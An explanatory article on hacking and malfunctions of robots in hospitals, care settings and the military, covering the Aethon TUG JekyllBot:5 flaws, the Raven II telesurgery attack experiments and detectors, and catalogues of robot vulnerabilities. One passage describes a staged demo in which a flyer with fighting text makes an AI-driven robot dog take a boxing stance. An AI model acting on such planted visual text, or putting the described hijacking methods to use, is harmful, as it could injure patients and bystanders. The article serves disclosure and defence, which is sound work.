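# Security breaches and malfunctions in robots used in hospitals, elder care, child care and the military

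## How robots in care and military service can be taken over or fail

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics builds for armed forces and security teams. In 2026 Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published an advisory on three flaws in the robot's control software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), one flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it, watch through its cameras and trigger its emergency stop without logging in, and INCIBE listed no fix.

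Robots now carry medicines along hospital corridors, hold instruments during operations, keep older people company, teach and amuse children, and scout or carry weapons for armed forces. They can hurt people in two broad ways, when an outsider takes control or when they malfunction. A malfunction here means that, with no attacker involved, a robot fails to work as designed or does harm because the design was wrong. Engineers have worried about malfunctions for much longer than about attacks. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, dates the first death caused by a robot to 1979, and safety standards grew out of the response to it. Research on break-ins gathered pace only around 2016. Many robots therefore come from an engineering tradition that guarded against accidents but not intruders.

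### From a command to a movement

To send a delivery robot to the laboratory with blood samples, a nurse picks the destination in an app, or a planning program orders the trip from a timetable. The request passes through an account on a cloud service to the fleet server, the computer that sends tasks to a group of robots and monitors them. The fleet server passes it over Wi-Fi to the robot's onboard computer, which plans a route, compares it with what the cameras and laser scanners detect, and calculates a speed for each wheel. Motor controllers use firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, to turn those speeds into electric current.

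Not every robot has all of these steps. A companion robot in a private flat may have no fleet server. In teleoperation, a person such as a surgeon or soldier controls the robot from a distance, and a continuous stream of their hand movements replaces the planned route.

An outsider can gain access wherever the receiving machine obeys a command without authentication, that is, without checking who or what sent it. Elsayed (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems*, uses the term "trust boundaries" for the points where a command passes from sender to receiver. They lie between user and device, between device and cloud, along the chain from sensors to motors, and wherever a manufacturer connects another company's service.

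Cloud services are an attractive target because one service can connect to many robots. In 2026 a researcher known as tokay0 found that the digital certificate in one Shark robot vacuum gave permission to command other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region, and proved it by taking control of a second vacuum that tokay0 also owned. The maker fixed the flaw on its own servers in July, so owners had nothing to install, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. A vacuum can do little damage, but the same kind of attack on a robot with an arm would be more serious. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, describes how a false instruction can enter the cloud as a task, become a properly formatted command, and cause an unauthorised movement.

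Many robots' onboard computers use the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software that carries messages between a robot's sensors, planning programs and motors. ROS's original designers left security to third parties. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271*, an entry in a public catalogue of flaws, records that a bad set-up in mobile robots from the company MiR exposed these internal messages to the robot's network connections. An intruder at a wired port could take control of the whole robot, and another flaw made this possible over the wireless network.

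The most an intruder can gain at this level is root access, which is full control over a computer, including the power to change its software. Yarbo, which sells robots that mow grass and clear snow, gave all its machines the same root password, and a firmware update could restore that password after an owner changed it. Andreas Makris, the researcher who found this, estimated that it affected more than 11,000 machines, according to *Исследователь нашел бэкдор и множество уязвимостей в газонокосилках-роботах* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Хакер.

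A robot that acts on what its camera sees can be attacked without network access. At a security conference in Taiwan in 2026, the security company VicOne showed a robot dog trained to make a heart sign at a picture of a smiling woman and to take up a boxing stance at a picture of a boxer. When researchers put a flyer with bold text about fighting in front of the smiling woman, the dog raised its fists, according to *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* from the Taiwanese outlet iThome. The demonstration was staged on the presenters' own robot, so it shows that such an attack is possible but gives little indication of how often it would work on a robot in service.

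All of these points can also fail without an attack. A nurse taps the wrong ward, a scanner misses a glass door, or a stop command arrives half a second late. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, lists failures of sensing, control and timing, along with changes that occur as a robot continues to learn. It adds that a robot can violate the terms of its task even when it executes every motion correctly. For example, it might deliver medicine smoothly to the wrong bed. Attackers can exploit the same gap, since a false message may pass every format check and still be wrong for the situation, such as an order to lower an arm while someone's hand is underneath.

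An attack and a malfunction may look identical to someone standing next to the robot, though the remedies differ. Restarting the robot may clear a software glitch, but it can leave an intruder with access.

### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, whatever the cause. Security is protection against deliberate, unauthorised access or interference. Mayoral-Vilches reports an older distinction, in which safety means that nothing bad happens naturally and security means that nothing bad happens intentionally. The problem is that a hijacked robot running over a patient would then not count as a safety failure. Mayoral-Vilches instead treats security as a precondition of safety, which seems right for any robot on a network but less obviously right for one with no connection at all.

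A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has done so. Some vulnerabilities are in the safety equipment itself. Many robots have a separate safety controller, a small computer that stops the motors when a scanner or a button signals danger. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) describes one such controller, made by SICK, with default login details that an attacker could use to disable the safety features. The robot would then keep driving but would no longer stop for a person in its path.

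Safety features can also weaken security. A stop control has to work for whoever reaches it first, so there is a reason to require few checks before it responds. But if the stop command can also be sent over a network, a stranger can use it to disable the robot. On the Vision 60, the stop command was among those that needed no login. Losing a robot at the wrong moment may in itself harm a patrol or a hospital pharmacy waiting on a delivery.

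Security measures can get in the way of safety. A password prompt can delay a carer who needs the controls by several seconds. Elsayed points out that people who use assistive technology often have limited mobility or technical skill, so security measures can become a barrier for them. According to Mayoral-Vilches, office computers last three to five years and are updated often, while robots last ten years or more and are updated very rarely because the installations are complex. Operators also have a safety reason to delay updates. An update closes known security holes, but it also changes the software on a working robot, and a new error could injure people nearby.

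### Emergency stops and safe states

An emergency stop, or E-stop, is a control, typically a red button, that halts a robot's motion at once. A safe state is the condition a system should enter when something goes wrong, such as standing still with its arms locked. Pressing the E-stop often puts the robot in a safe state, but not always.

Engineers treat the E-stop as a supplement to other protections. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a design study for a two-legged factory robot, gives the button this role in line with the European standard EN ISO 13850. The main protection is the layout of the workspace together with a light curtain, a row of beams across the open side that stops the robot when someone breaks them. After any stop, the robot must stay stopped until an operator clears the cause and confirms this on a control panel.

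The button ranks second because it depends on a person seeing the danger, understanding it and reacting in time. *Somatic Safety* (2025), a study of dancers working with robot arms, includes a 40-second recording of such a moment. A dancer who had taken off their prostheses was leaning back on cushions while the team tested a robot's movement. One team member's only task was to watch with her hand over the red button. The arm reached its highest point, changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. She pressed the button about two seconds later, when the arm was close to the dancer's thigh. The soft furniture, which the team had added for safety, may have made it harder for the dancer to get away. Few care homes could spare a member of staff just to watch a robot and press the button.

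The rule against automatic restart is also based on the assumption that whoever resets the machine can see what is in front of it. On the Yarbo robots, a remote operator could release the mower again after someone had pressed the physical stop button. Хакер reported that Makris demonstrated the remote control by driving another person's mower towards a journalist from The Verge who was lying in front of it.

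Stopping is itself dangerous for some robots. A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, so the humanoid study defines its safe state as standing balanced. Four-legged robots have the same problem on stairs or a narrow ledge. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites measurements in which the impact speed of uncontrolled falls was about three times that of a controlled descent. If an intrusion alarm directly cuts the power, an attacker can therefore set off the alarm to drop the robot on anyone below. The survey calls instead for a stable posture that suits the terrain and the position of the legs, which the robot must reach in less than a second.

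If a surgical robot's arm freezes while its instrument is inside a patient, the tip stays in the tissue while the patient's body moves with each breath. If the joints go slack, the tip may drop. The patient needs an arm that holds its position and then lets staff release the instrument and draw it out by hand. A driverless vehicle that stops in moving traffic to avoid a collision may cause one, but pulling over requires working steering and sensors, which may be the parts that have failed. A robot that fails while lifting someone out of bed still has to lower them. In each of these cases, a designer needs to know where the person is to choose the safe state.

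### The people near the robot

Hospitals, elder care, child care and armed forces use very different machines, but the people around them share some disadvantages. They depend on the robot for something they need, such as a medicine, a call to a relative or a warning of an incoming attack. Many cannot move away or object. An anaesthetised patient can do neither, a frail person may manage only slowly, a small child may not know that anything is wrong, and a soldier or civilian in a weapon's path may not know it is there. Few staff are watching, and those who are may accept the machine's output too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

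*Physical AI* uses the term "intervention authority" for who or what can modify, reject or replace a robot's action, and argues that detecting a fault prevents harm only if somebody can intervene in time. Who can intervene varies widely by setting. In an operating theatre, a trained team is present, and the surgeon can finish many procedures without the robot. In a hospital corridor, passers-by may never have had any instruction about the robot. In a private home, the person with the authority is often a relative or a care service some miles away, connected through the same network that an intruder might be using. Elsayed sensibly recommends that users or caregivers be able to override abnormal behaviour, but this works only if one of them is present and able to act. When a robot is used with children, the adult who bought it may be in another room, and the child may treat it as a friend.

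Armed forces have trained operators and clear chains of command, but they also have opponents with the money, skill and motive to attack their robots, whereas perhaps nobody in particular wants to attack a care home's robot. The safe response to a malfunction also differs between the two settings. The enemy can capture a military robot that stops and waits for help, and a defensive weapon that shuts down leaves the people it was protecting exposed.

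### Counting known flaws

Most of what the public knows about weaknesses in robots comes from catalogues. A researcher who discloses a flaw usually obtains a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. The official CVE list holds little more than this identifier, a brief description and references. The announcement *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* points out that the list contains no information on risk, impact or fixes. Many flaws also receive a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 that does not measure physical harm.

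On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported its first results, from data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby, among all assessed records | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
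| Attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user, among robot records | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed fix, among robot records | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Judged able to have serious effects on physical safety, among robot records | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws required someone to touch the hardware, so locked doors would have done little against most of them. The most worrying figure for hospitals and care homes is the share of flaws with a confirmed fix, which was lower than the 90% for AI software. Even a published fix helps only the owners who install it.

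The group has some stake in the subject. A description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, says it is the work of the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7, and VicOne sells security for robots. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community a "vendor-neutral program". This stake is no reason to doubt the counts of logins and fixes, which others can check against the public records. There is more reason for caution about the 81 records with physical consequences, because they rest on the group's own judgement. The group stresses that they are not proven attacks.

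These shares do not measure how often robots harm people. Calculating that rate requires the number of people hurt and either the number of robots in use or the hours they worked, and a list of flaws doesn't include these figures. One record may concern a laboratory prototype and another tens of thousands of machines. The number of records also depends on who has looked for flaws. The company Alias Robotics catalogued both the MiR and the SICK flaws in 2020, while a maker whose robots nobody has examined would have no recorded flaws.

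A high severity score does not show that attackers have used a flaw. In May 2026 a flaw in the software of Universal Robots, whose arms work alongside people in factories, received a severity score of 9.8. Attackers could run commands on the arm's controller without logging in if they could reach it over the network and the owner had switched on a particular service. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* reported that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, knew of no attacks that used the flaw. According to the tally *openrobotics robot operating system Vulnerabilities*, ROS has 33 CVE records since 2020, and working attack code is public for 22 of them, but none appears in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This is only mildly reassuring, because a flaw enters the catalogue after somebody has noticed and reported an attack, and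 Mayoral-Vilches says that checking log files is not an established practice among robot operators.

Claims about robot security also tend to mix four things: what someone has shown to be possible, what someone did in a test, what happened to real people, and what people only fear. In July 2026 VicOne announced that it had tracked more than 20 "security incidents and vulnerability disclosures" over 18 months, which counts attacks and reports of flaws together. The Universal Robots flaw is an example of what is possible, and the drive towards the journalist was a test.

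Such databases do not include malfunctions, because no attacker is involved. Evidence about malfunctions comes from accident investigations, injury reports and recalls. A recall corrects or removes a product already in use. For a medical device, this may mean only an on-site repair, with the robot back in use the same week.

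## Hospital delivery robots: the Aethon TUG flaws

The TUG is a driverless motorised cart that carries medicines, laboratory samples, meals, linen and waste around hospitals. Aethon, a Pittsburgh company owned by ST Engineering of Singapore, released the first one in 2004. IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots* (2022) reports that, by Aethon's count, more than 150 hospitals used TUGs, 37 of them in the US Department of Veterans Affairs system. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had 27 TUGs at its Mission Bay hospital, and they made more than 157,000 trips in a year, according to KFF Health News' *R2D2’s Next Assignment*.

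The robots are slow but heavy when loaded. Stanford Medicine's *Robots join the workforce at the new Stanford Hospital* (2019) puts their speed at about 2 miles per hour. Aethon's *T3* data sheet, for a more recent model, gives a top speed of 76 cm per second, a slow walk, and a load of 340 kg. The longer version in Aethon's *T3XL* sheet carries 454 kg. These loads exclude the robot's own weight, which neither sheet gives.

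A TUG navigates using a stored map of the building. Machine Design's *Robots making rounds* describes an older model with infrared and ultrasonic sensors that detect people and drip stands. When something is in the way, the robot stops, announces "Waiting to proceed" and steers around it. *JekyllBot:5 flaws allow hacking TUG autonomous mobile robots in hospitals* (Paganini, 2022) explains that the robot communicates with lifts, fire alarms and automatic doors over Wi-Fi. To change floors, it sends a request to the lift's control system, and according to Aethon's *T3 and T3XL* page, the company can make sure that the cabin arrives empty.

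The fleet server, which Aethon calls the TUG Home Base Server, communicates constantly with the robots, the lift panels and the computers on which staff open the management console. Remote control was a selling point, and Robotics & Automation News (2017) reported on Aethon software that let a customer's engineers control any robot in their fleet, even from another site.

### From a lift to the fleet server

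In December 2021 Asher Brass, a researcher at the Israeli security company Cynerio, noticed odd network traffic from a lift while working at a customer's hospital. Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes how this led to a server with an open web portal. The portal showed the robots' status, hospital maps, and pictures and video from the robots' cameras. Further work showed that an outsider could also control the robots.

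This hospital had not connected its TUG system to the internet, so an attacker would first have needed a way into the hospital's network. Other hospitals had left theirs exposed to the internet. Brass told IT Brew about opening another hospital's console remotely and seeing photographs from inside the building.

It is not entirely clear how far the researchers went. Cynerio reported that it could control robots at the exposed hospitals from its own laboratory and had been able to send them commands. It added that its researchers had not tried most of the harmful actions because that would have been dangerous. But IT Brew reported that Brass said he never tried to exploit the flaws. The accounts are consistent only if "exploit" means using the flaws to do damage. The researchers certainly viewed the cameras and apparently sent some commands, but they inferred many of the worse outcomes from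 the controls they could see.

Cynerio warned the hospital, reported the flaws to Aethon through CISA, and made them public on 12 April 2022 under the name JekyllBot:5. The next day, the US health department's HC3 passed CISA's advisory on to hospitals in its *ICS Advisory* (2022).

### Five flaws in one server

CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* advisory lists five vulnerabilities, which affected every version of the server software before Version 24:

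| CVE number | CVSS score | Type of flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-1070 | 9.8 | Control channel open to outsiders | Take control of the robots |
| CVE-2022-1066 | 8.2 | Missing authorisation check | Add administrators; change or delete other users |
| CVE-2022-26423 | 8.2 | Missing authorisation check | Obtain users' passwords in scrambled form |
| CVE-2022-27494 | 7.6 | Unsafe handling of text in the console's "Reports" tab | Run code in the browser of a member of staff |
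| CVE-2022-1059 | 7.6 | Unsafe handling of text in the console's "Load" tab | Run code in the browser of a member of staff |

The server and the robots exchanged messages over the control channel. Anyone who could reach this channel could set a robot's speed, cancel its task, send it into a lift or open its drawers. None of this required the web console, so a hospital that had blocked the console would still have been exposed.

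Authorisation means checking whether a user is allowed to do what they ask. Without that check, a stranger could have created an administrator account and deleted the real administrators, locking the hospital out of its fleet. The stranger could also have deleted the account that Aethon used for remote support, and Brass did not know whether the company could have undone the deletion or had another way in. Ducklin reports in *Hospital robot system gets five critical security holes patched* that the second missing check exposed passwords that the server had scrambled so weakly that attackers could have recovered many of them.

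The two console flaws put staff computers at risk because the console could pass an attacker's code to a browser as if it were part of the page. In the "Reports" tab, the code stayed in a saved report until someone opened it. The "Load" tab sent the code straight back in reply to a doctored request. The attacker could then take over an administrator's session or install malware. CISA rated both flaws as requiring action by a user, although Cynerio (2022) said in its announcement that the TUG flaws required none.

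Cynerio traced the attacks to one design error. The console's security checks ran in the user's web browser, where the user could bypass them, and the server did not repeat them. The robots accepted any command from the server. Better sensors or stronger locks on a TUG would not have helped it detect a forged command, because the command came from the same server that normally controlled it.

The server was therefore a single point of failure, a part whose loss endangers everything that depends on it. Brass told IT Brew that one server might be in contact with a dozen to more than 100 robots. The server was also connected to the lifts. An attacker who broke into it would have gained access to the whole fleet and a way into the building's equipment, rather than control of a single cart.

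### What an intruder could have done

Cynerio, which sells security to hospitals, gives the longest list of possible harms. CISA's advisory confirms the flaws but is much less specific about the consequences for patients.

Surveillance is the most credible threat, because the researchers carried it out. Ducklin describes sample images, taken with permission, that showed a corridor, the inside of a lift and the approach to a charging station. It is less clear how much a spy would have learnt about patients. Mercy's *Meet TUG* page says that the robots don't enter patient rooms, and at UCSF they mostly stayed in corridors and at nurses' stations. They could still have filmed a patient on a trolley or a chart on a desk. Aethon said that its system "does not interact with any sensitive data". This may be true of its databases, but it is hard to reconcile with cameras that attackers could access.

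An intruder could also have delayed medicines by cancelling deliveries, and the harm would have depended on what the robots carried. The review *Use of Robots in Critical Care* summarises one TUG study in which the robots carried neither controlled drugs nor "stat" medicines, which patients need immediately. Those robots were sometimes out of service because of power and cart problems, so the pharmacy presumably had another way to deliver. Replacing a whole fleet would be harder. Robots at MedStar Washington Hospital Center deliver nearly 80,000 medications a year, or about 220 a day, according to AAMC's *Robots make the rounds*.

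Stealing medicine would have been harder. Aethon's *Change Healthcare* page advertises pharmacy carts that require a fingerprint and a PIN. Cynerio said the control channel could open medicine drawers, but did not say whether this worked on drawers with a fingerprint lock. The thief or an accomplice would also have had to stand beside the robot at the right moment.

An intruder could block a lift just by repeatedly sending robots into it. UNC Health Care's *The TUG Robots Are Coming* (2018) tells staff not to get into a lift with a TUG, so each false trip would have made the lift unavailable to everyone else. This would matter most in a hospital where robots and patients share lifts. Cynerio also claimed that intruders could shut down lifts and door locks altogether, a more serious threat, but one supported by less evidence.

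McKeon notes in *JekyllBot:5 Vulnerabilities Impact Mobile Robot Used in Healthcare* that most attackers want money and have no incentive to harm patients. Such attackers might have ignored the robots and used the console flaws to install ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Ducklin considers this no less dangerous than the more dramatic scenarios, because ransomware usually disrupts far more of a hospital than its delivery robots.

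### Would a hijacked TUG have stopped for a person?

Cynerio warned that attackers could crash the robots into people, but it didn't describe any test of this. In normal use, the obstacle sensors worked fairly well. When a visitor to UCSF stepped in front of a moving TUG, it stopped 2 feet away. But a nurse there told KFF Health News about seeing TUGs run into computers, glass doors and each other.

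The danger from a hijacked TUG depends on which sensors would still have worked with an intruder in control. Cynerio's list of available commands includes turning the robot's navigation laser on and off, so the laser was not a dependable safeguard. The list has no such command for the infrared and ultrasonic sensors. If these could stop the motors regardless of the server's commands, a hijacked TUG would still have halted in front of a person. But the console also had a joystick for driving robots by hand, and such controls sometimes override obstacle detection so that an operator can free a stuck robot. Neither Cynerio nor CISA said whether this joystick did, or whether a TUG stops when its laser is turned off.

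Most adults could step away from a cart moving at 76 cm per second, but a patient with a walking frame might not, and a loaded cart could pin someone against a wall. Even small delivery robots may cause injuries. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports a lawsuit by an elderly parking attendant at Arizona State University, who alleges that a food delivery robot backed into her and knocked her down.

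### What ward staff would have seen

Staff might not have noticed that a TUG had been hijacked, because they were used to robots stopping for no obvious reason. Nurses at UCSF used the name "Tug of war" for the times when two robots got stuck, each waiting for the other to pass. A cancelled delivery would have looked like a late one, and staff would have seen no sign of an intruder who only watched through the cameras.

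Staff could track the robots on a screen. At Scripps, a San Diego hospital group, they monitor ten TUGs on iPads. Such a display can show that a robot is in the wrong place. But if the display gets its information from the fleet server, an intruder on that server may be able to falsify the information or lock staff out.

The remaining defence was the red stop button on the robot. UNC Health Care told staff to press it in an emergency and move the TUG to the side, but otherwise to step out of its way and not touch it while it was moving. This is sensible advice for a working robot, but it would also have given a hijacked one a clear path. The guidance covered fires and blocked corridors but not a robot behaving strangely. With a large fleet, staff would also have had to find each robot and stop it by hand. Cynerio did not say whether a remote user could restart a TUG after someone had pressed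 the button, as was possible with the Yarbo mowers.

### The repair

Version 24 of Aethon's server software fixed the flaws. Aethon also patched the robots at each customer hospital, and some needed new firmware and an operating system update. Meanwhile, it changed the firewalls at hospitals with exposed systems to block access from the internet. According to CISA, Aethon checked that firewalls were active and the software was up to date at every site. IT Brew reported that patches came out a week after Brass contacted CISA, but WITF's *Autonomous robots used at UPMC and other hospitals are found to have* (2022) described work over several months. Both may be right if the first patches came quickly and the firmware took longer.

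CISA knew of no public attack code aimed at these flaws, and Aethon's chief executive, Peter Seiff, said nobody had exploited them at any site. Cynerio found no evidence of an attack either. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had used the flaws to cause obvious disruption, but weak evidence that nobody had used them to spy. Brass told WITF that someone could have been taking pictures of medical information for a long time and "we would have no way of knowing it".

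The main way to prevent all this would have been to have the server check every request itself. Separating the robots' network from the rest of the hospital's would have limited the damage. The Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC, which uses TUGs, told WITF that its equipment was not accessible from the internet. That keeps out remote attackers but not necessarily someone inside the building. Brass said that anyone with a laptop in a hospital lobby could have watched the camera feeds, though only if the lobby network reached the server.

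Such checks may not clearly belong to any one department. Brass described the robots as "technically not clinical", and UNC treats them as carts under fire and safety codes, so US security law for medical devices may not cover them.

### Delivery robots since 2025

A similar weakness became public in 2025 in delivery robots made by Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company. The robots work mainly in restaurants but also in hospitals. Red Hot Cyber's *Hackable restaurant robots could serve sushi… at the attacker’s home* (2025) reported that attackers could send the robots anywhere and make them carry out arbitrary commands. As with the TUG, the flaw was in the control software, which made no further security checks after a user logged in. One Pudu model, the FlashBot, can operate lifts.

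Pudu's response was very different from Aethon's. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, by the researcher BobDaHacker, reports that Pudu's sales, support and technical teams ignored the warnings, as did more than 50 employees who received an email on 21 August. BobDaHacker then wrote to large customers, including a Japanese group with over 7,000 restaurants, and Pudu replied within 48 hours. This is one side's account, and it concerns what an attacker could have done rather than an attack on a hospital. But it suggests that a hospital can't count on the maker of its robots to tell it about a flaw.

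Some newer hospital robots are also much faster than the TUG. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes the Zhisaila C2, a delivery robot that carries infusions to the wards of a Chinese hospital at 2 metres per second. At that speed, a robot as heavy as a T3 would have about seven times the kinetic energy that the T3 has at its top speed.

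## Attacks on a remotely operated surgical robot: the Raven II experiments

Unlike hospital delivery robots, most surgical robots are teleoperated, usually by a surgeon at a console in the same room as the patient. In telesurgery, the console is in another building or country, and an attacker may be able to reach the network that connects it to the robot. In 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a leased private line. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) notes that recent studies have moved to commercial 5G and fibre networks, which cost less but put the surgeon's commands on shared equipment.

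The best-known security experiments on a remotely operated surgical robot took place at the University of Washington. They used the Raven II, a two-armed research robot that the university had developed and that was not approved for use on patients. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) wrote *To Make a Robot Secure* with battlefields and disaster areas in mind, where the last link to the robot might be a drone or a satellite.

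### From the surgeon's hands to the instrument

The console measures how far the surgeon's hands have moved and turned since the last message. It sends this change to the robot in a packet, a short network message, about 1,000 times a second. Each packet also carries the state of the grippers, a sequence number that gives the packet's place in the order, and a checksum, a number for detecting corrupted data. The network does not resend lost packets, but each movement is so small that losing a few normally makes little difference.

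*Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the robot then moves its arms. Its computer adds the change to the instrument's current position to get a target. It calculates the joint positions needed to reach that target, then the torque, or turning force, that each motor must supply. An interface board converts the torques into electrical signals, and the motors pull cables that move the arm. Sensors send the motors' positions back to the computer, which corrects any error in the next cycle, a millisecond later. The arms follow the surgeon only while the surgeon presses a foot pedal, and releasing the pedal applies the brakes.

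The same network returns video and, on some consoles, touch feedback to the surgeon, who uses them to judge the next movement. Late or false feedback can therefore lead even a careful surgeon to make a harmful movement.

### Three kinds of attack

Bonaci and colleagues classified attacks by their effect on the surgeon. In the first class, the attacker delays, discards or changes the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot. In the second, the attacker leaves the commands intact but alters what the surgeon sees or feels. In the third, called hijacking, the robot follows the attacker's commands instead of the surgeon's.

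The team tested altered commands and hijacking but did not test false feedback on its own. They expected a false-feedback attack to be harder to carry out, because the robot sends back so much data, and harder to detect.

For the tests, the researchers connected the console, the robot and an attacking computer to one network. The operators were 20 engineering and computing students aged 19 to 28. Earlier research had found that surgeons and non-surgeons perform simple robotic tasks about equally well after enough practice. The students had to move three rubber blocks from the left side of a pegboard to the right, an easier version of a standard exercise for trainee surgeons.

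The robot still worked when about 55% of packets were lost at random, but it had difficulty gripping the blocks. At 90% loss it was almost unusable. Delay had a much greater effect. The published times for three students average 46 seconds without added delay and about 310 seconds across six patterns of delay, which is nearly seven times as long, although the paper reports a fivefold slowdown. Most of the ten students who rated the tasks found an irregular delay of 100 to 250 milliseconds the hardest, but the sample was too small to distinguish the patterns statistically.

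These results probably overstate the effect of delay on experienced surgeons. The University of Illinois Chicago has since reported that surgeons operated safely with a total delay of 378 milliseconds. Their training may explain the difference, or a steady delay may be easier to get used to than an irregular one.

When the team changed the content of commands, for example by reversing the grippers or the arm movements, the students adapted within about 1.5 seconds. All five whose ratings appear in the paper finished the task, but students dropped rubber blocks, moved the arms out of the permitted area or triggered the emergency stop. During surgery, 1.5 seconds of wrong movement with a blade next to an artery could be disastrous.

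Hijacking the robot was even easier. The Raven II accepted correctly formatted packets from any source, and a flaw in how it handled packet order let the attacking computer's commands replace the operator's. The team could then control the robot while commands from the operator's console had no effect.

### Flooding the connection

An attacker can also disrupt the robot without reading or changing any commands, by flooding the network with useless data. In a companion study, Bonaci, Yan and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental Analysis of Denial-of-Service Attacks on Teleoperated Robotic Systems*, asked six students to move plastic cylinders onto pegs during floods of different strengths. They analysed the results with Fitts' law, which relates the time *T* for a movement to the distance *D* and width *W* of the target:

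*T* = *a* + *b* log₂(1 + *D*/*W*)

Here *a* is a fixed time for starting, gripping and releasing, and *b* is the extra time for each step up in difficulty. The researchers measured performance as 1/*b*, which fell from 9.2 without an attack to 8.6 in a moderate flood and 0.9 in a severe one.

Movements slowed much less than this tenfold fall suggests. In the severe flood, they took on average only about 32% to 65% longer than without an attack, depending on the pegs and distances. The index fell so far because harder targets now took noticeably longer than easy ones, whereas without an attack there had been almost no difference. The researchers also found signs that students improved with practice, even on a bad connection.

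### What an operator might blame instead

Attacks that delay packets, drop them or flood the network are the easiest to mistake for a poor connection, because they cause the same late, jerky movements. Surgeons have no agreed limit beyond which a delay should make them suspicious. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026) cites surgeons who accept delays of up to 200 milliseconds, but also studies in which delays of 50 to 135 milliseconds hindered the work.

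Small changes to the commanded position were the least noticeable that Bonaci and colleagues made, as long as the arm stayed within its permitted range. They could pass for the operator's own clumsiness. A reversed gripper is obvious but may look like a fault in the robot. Hijacking may be obvious or subtle, depending on what the attacker does with the arms.

The team concluded that four of the five students had noticed the altered commands and one apparently had not. This is weak evidence about surgeons, because the team inferred who had noticed from how difficult the students found the task. The students also knew an attack might come, whereas a surgeon would have no particular reason to expect one during an operation.

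### Using the emergency stop to halt surgery

The Raven II's software halts the whole robot if a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. This protects the patient and staff when an operator's hand slips or the software fails. But it also let an attacker stop the robot by sending a dangerous command. Bonaci and colleagues stopped it with a single packet, and kept the operator from restarting it by sending the packet repeatedly.

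The safety check stopped the robot as its designers intended, so the attacker did not need access to the stop command, unlike on the Vision 60. The check makes the robot safer against errors but less available when people need it. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* warns that interrupting a robot in contact with a patient can cause major harm.

Looser limits would make the stop harder to trigger but would block fewer dangerous movements. A better design would check who sent a command before checking how far the command would move the arm. The robot could then discard a forged command without stopping.

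Authentication does not prevent every attack, because the Raven II also stopped when too many packets went missing. In the flooding study, the researchers had to keep the severe flood just weak enough to avoid this. A remotely operated robot cannot safely keep moving without instructions, so anyone who can block every connection can stop the remote part of an operation and leave the patient dependent on the people in the room.

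### Predicting the effect of a command

Authentication also fails if the attacker is already inside the robot's computer. Alemzadeh and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, assumed that an intruder had broken into a hospital's network and installed malicious software on the Raven II's control computer. The robot compared motor commands with fixed limits but did not check them again before they reached the motors, so the malicious software could change the commands after the check. When it did, the real robot's arms jumped abruptly, which broke the cables in a few cases.

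The researchers responded with a model that predicts what each command will do. It contains equations for the motors and for the three joints that most affect the instrument's position. From the robot's current state and the next motor command, it calculates where the motors and joints will be a millisecond later and how fast they will be moving.

The detector was designed to catch any command that would make the instrument's tip jump more than 1 millimetre within 1 to 2 milliseconds, a limit based on advice from surgeons. To set the alarm thresholds, the team measured speeds and accelerations in 600 fault-free runs. To reduce false alarms, the detector responds only if motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed are all abnormal. It can then hold the robot in its last safe position or trigger an emergency stop before the command takes effect.

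The team compared the model with the Raven II's existing checks in 3,286 simulated runs:

| Attack | Method | Harmful cases detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False surgeon's commands | Physics model | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| False surgeon's commands | Existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| False motor commands | Physics model | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| False motor commands | Existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |

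The model detected far more attacks than the existing checks, and detected them earlier, since those checks often responded only after the arm had jumped. But it also raised more false alarms, and a rate of about one in eight would be hard to accept if each alarm halted an operation. The rate applies to simulated runs, so hospitals can't use it to predict the number of false alarms per hour of surgery.

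### Tampering with the robot's own readings

The 2016 method examines commands, so it cannot detect an attacker who falsifies the joint positions the robot sends back. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) used a program trained to recognise normal motion to look for such tampering. They added false readings to recordings from a real Raven II and did not attack a running robot.

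The program scored samples of data lasting about a quarter of a second each. The researchers looked for the smallest error that would make a tampered sample score higher than a clean one nine times out of ten. For a sudden error, this was equivalent to 0.14 mm at the instrument's tip. If the error built up gradually during the sample, it had to reach 1.3 mm, which is more than the 1 mm the researchers treat as the largest acceptable error in surgery.

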